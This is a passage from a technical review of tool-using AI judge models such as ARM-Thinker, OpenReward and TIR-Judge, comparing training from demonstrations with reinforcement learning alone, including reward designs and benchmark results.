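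The filter in the first two stages is stricter than an ordinary verdict filter. The judge picks the better video, or a tie, overall and on each of several dimensions, and a trace is kept only if all of these judgments match the labels. A random guess at one judgment is right a third of the time, so with three dimensions and an overall verdict, random guesses would all be right only 1 time in 81.

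The real chance of passing by luck is higher because the judgments are related. A video that looks better overall will often win on most dimensions, so a judge could guess the better video once and give the same answer for every dimension. This is still a practical way to remove some unsound traces without reading them, if people have labelled each dimension.

Wang and colleagues report that the finished seven-billion-parameter judge was 75.6% to 82.3% accurate on three tests of video preferences. Those scores reflect all three stages together, so they support the recipe as a whole but don't show how much GPT-4o's traces contributed.

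### Did ARM-Thinker learn without demonstrations?

ARM-Thinker seems at first to show that a judge can learn to use tools without demonstrations. *ARM-Thinker* states in its supplement that the judge learned to call tools "purely through reward-based optimization, without curated tool-use demonstrations". The main paper makes a similar claim and contrasts the judge with models that had direct supervision in tool use.

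Ding and colleagues' own description of the training contradicts this. They had stronger vision models write traces with explicit tool calls, filtered the traces for format, accuracy and successful use of a tool, and fine-tuned the student on those that passed. They explain that vision models have little ability to use new tools without this initial training. According to the supplement, this supervised stage used about 40,000 general examples and 6,000 from tasks that need tools.

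The claim is wrong as a description of the whole system, though it may be meant to cover only the reinforcement learning stage, where the model does choose when to call a tool. ARM-Thinker began with demonstrations, as TaTToo and TIR-Judge-Distill did, so it gives no evidence that tool use can emerge from rewards alone.

The results may even show how much a few demonstrations can do. The table compares the base model without tools to the trained judge with tools on the three parts of the judging benchmark. It also lists the approximate number of examples from each kind of task in the two stages.

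| Task | Supervised examples | Reinforcement learning prompts | Base model | ARM-Thinker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details in images | 4,000 | 20,000 | 51.8% | 67.6% |
| Long documents | 1,000 | 4,000 | 41.1% | 52.4% |
| Following instructions | 1,000 | None | 45.4% | 73.8% |

The largest gain was on instruction following, which had no prompts in the reinforcement learning stage. But the student had already imitated about 1,000 examples of this task, which weakens Ding and colleagues' interpretation that tool use learned on other tasks carries over. The task also suits a tool unusually well. The checks return "True" or "False" and the judge has to give the same kind of answer, so the student has little left to decide once it picks the right check.

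Tools account for only part of ARM-Thinker's improvement. With tools switched off, it scored 59.2% on the judging benchmark, 13 points above the base model, and using tools added another 5.4 points. Ding and colleagues call the version without tools comparable to the base model, which understates the effect of training. Most of the 40,000 general examples did not involve tools and may have made the model a better judge in other ways.

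They also varied the reward during reinforcement learning. When they rewarded only accuracy and format, the judge made about 0.7 tool calls per question and reached 77.5% accuracy. A fixed bonus for calling a tool raised these to about 1.15 calls and 78.5%. Their own reward, which gives extra credit for a successful call only when the answer is right, led to the highest accuracy, with about 1.12 calls.

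Even without a tool bonus, ARM-Thinker continued to call tools on many questions. OpenReward, which had no demonstrations, largely stopped searching under a similar reward. The demonstrations may have helped ARM-Thinker keep calling tools by making its early calls good enough to increase its reward. The two projects differ in many other ways, so this is only a suggestion, but it would be easy to test by training OpenReward again from a few thousand search traces.

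### When demonstrations are worth having

Hu and colleagues reject demonstrations in principle. They argue that imitation ties a model to fixed sequences of steps and keeps it from generalising beyond them, so they train OpenReward from preference labels with reinforcement learning alone. Their results show that this can work for models with four and seven billion parameters. But they did not compare OpenReward with a judge trained on search traces, so they have not tested their objection to imitation.

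OpenReward was also trained with more information than preference labels provide. Its reward includes a bonus for choosing the correct tool, so the training software must have a record of which tool suits each question. A demonstration would have supplied the same information. The model is still free to decide what to search for and how to use the result, but the bonus trains it to choose a tool already marked as correct.

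The usual argument for demonstrations is that reinforcement learning can't start until some attempts succeed. This applies less to judges than to models that solve problems. Xu and colleagues sample eight judgments for each prompt and learn from the prompt only if some are right and some wrong. If each judgment is right with probability p, the chance of such a mixture is

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

A judge that guesses at random between two answers has a p of 0.5, so the chance that its attempts at a prompt receive different rewards is over 99%. For a solver that succeeds once in a hundred attempts, the chance is under 8%.

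At first, most of those differences are luck. Over many prompts the luck averages out, and the model becomes more likely to run a check that makes right verdicts more likely, but only if it already runs that check occasionally. If it writes a useful check in 5% of its attempts, about a third of the groups of eight will contain at least one. More sampling won't help if it never writes one. Demonstrations are therefore most valuable when the untrained model can't operate the tool at all.

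This would explain why the projects differ. Qwen3 already wrote Python with few syntax errors, so TIR-Judge-Zero had useful checks to build on. VR-Thinker and ARM-Thinker gave vision models unfamiliar tools and formats, and their developers considered a supervised start necessary. OpenReward used search, which needs little more than a short query, and added a bonus to get the model to search.

Demonstrations may also reduce the computation needed for training. At eight billion parameters, the distilled judge matched TIR-Judge-Zero's average score after one pass through about 10,000 traces and, apparently, a single round of reinforcement learning. A developer with access to a strong teacher might reasonably prefer that to repeated cycles of training, especially for checking precise instructions. The distilled judge did worse at maths, so starting from the model's own traces would be better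 there.
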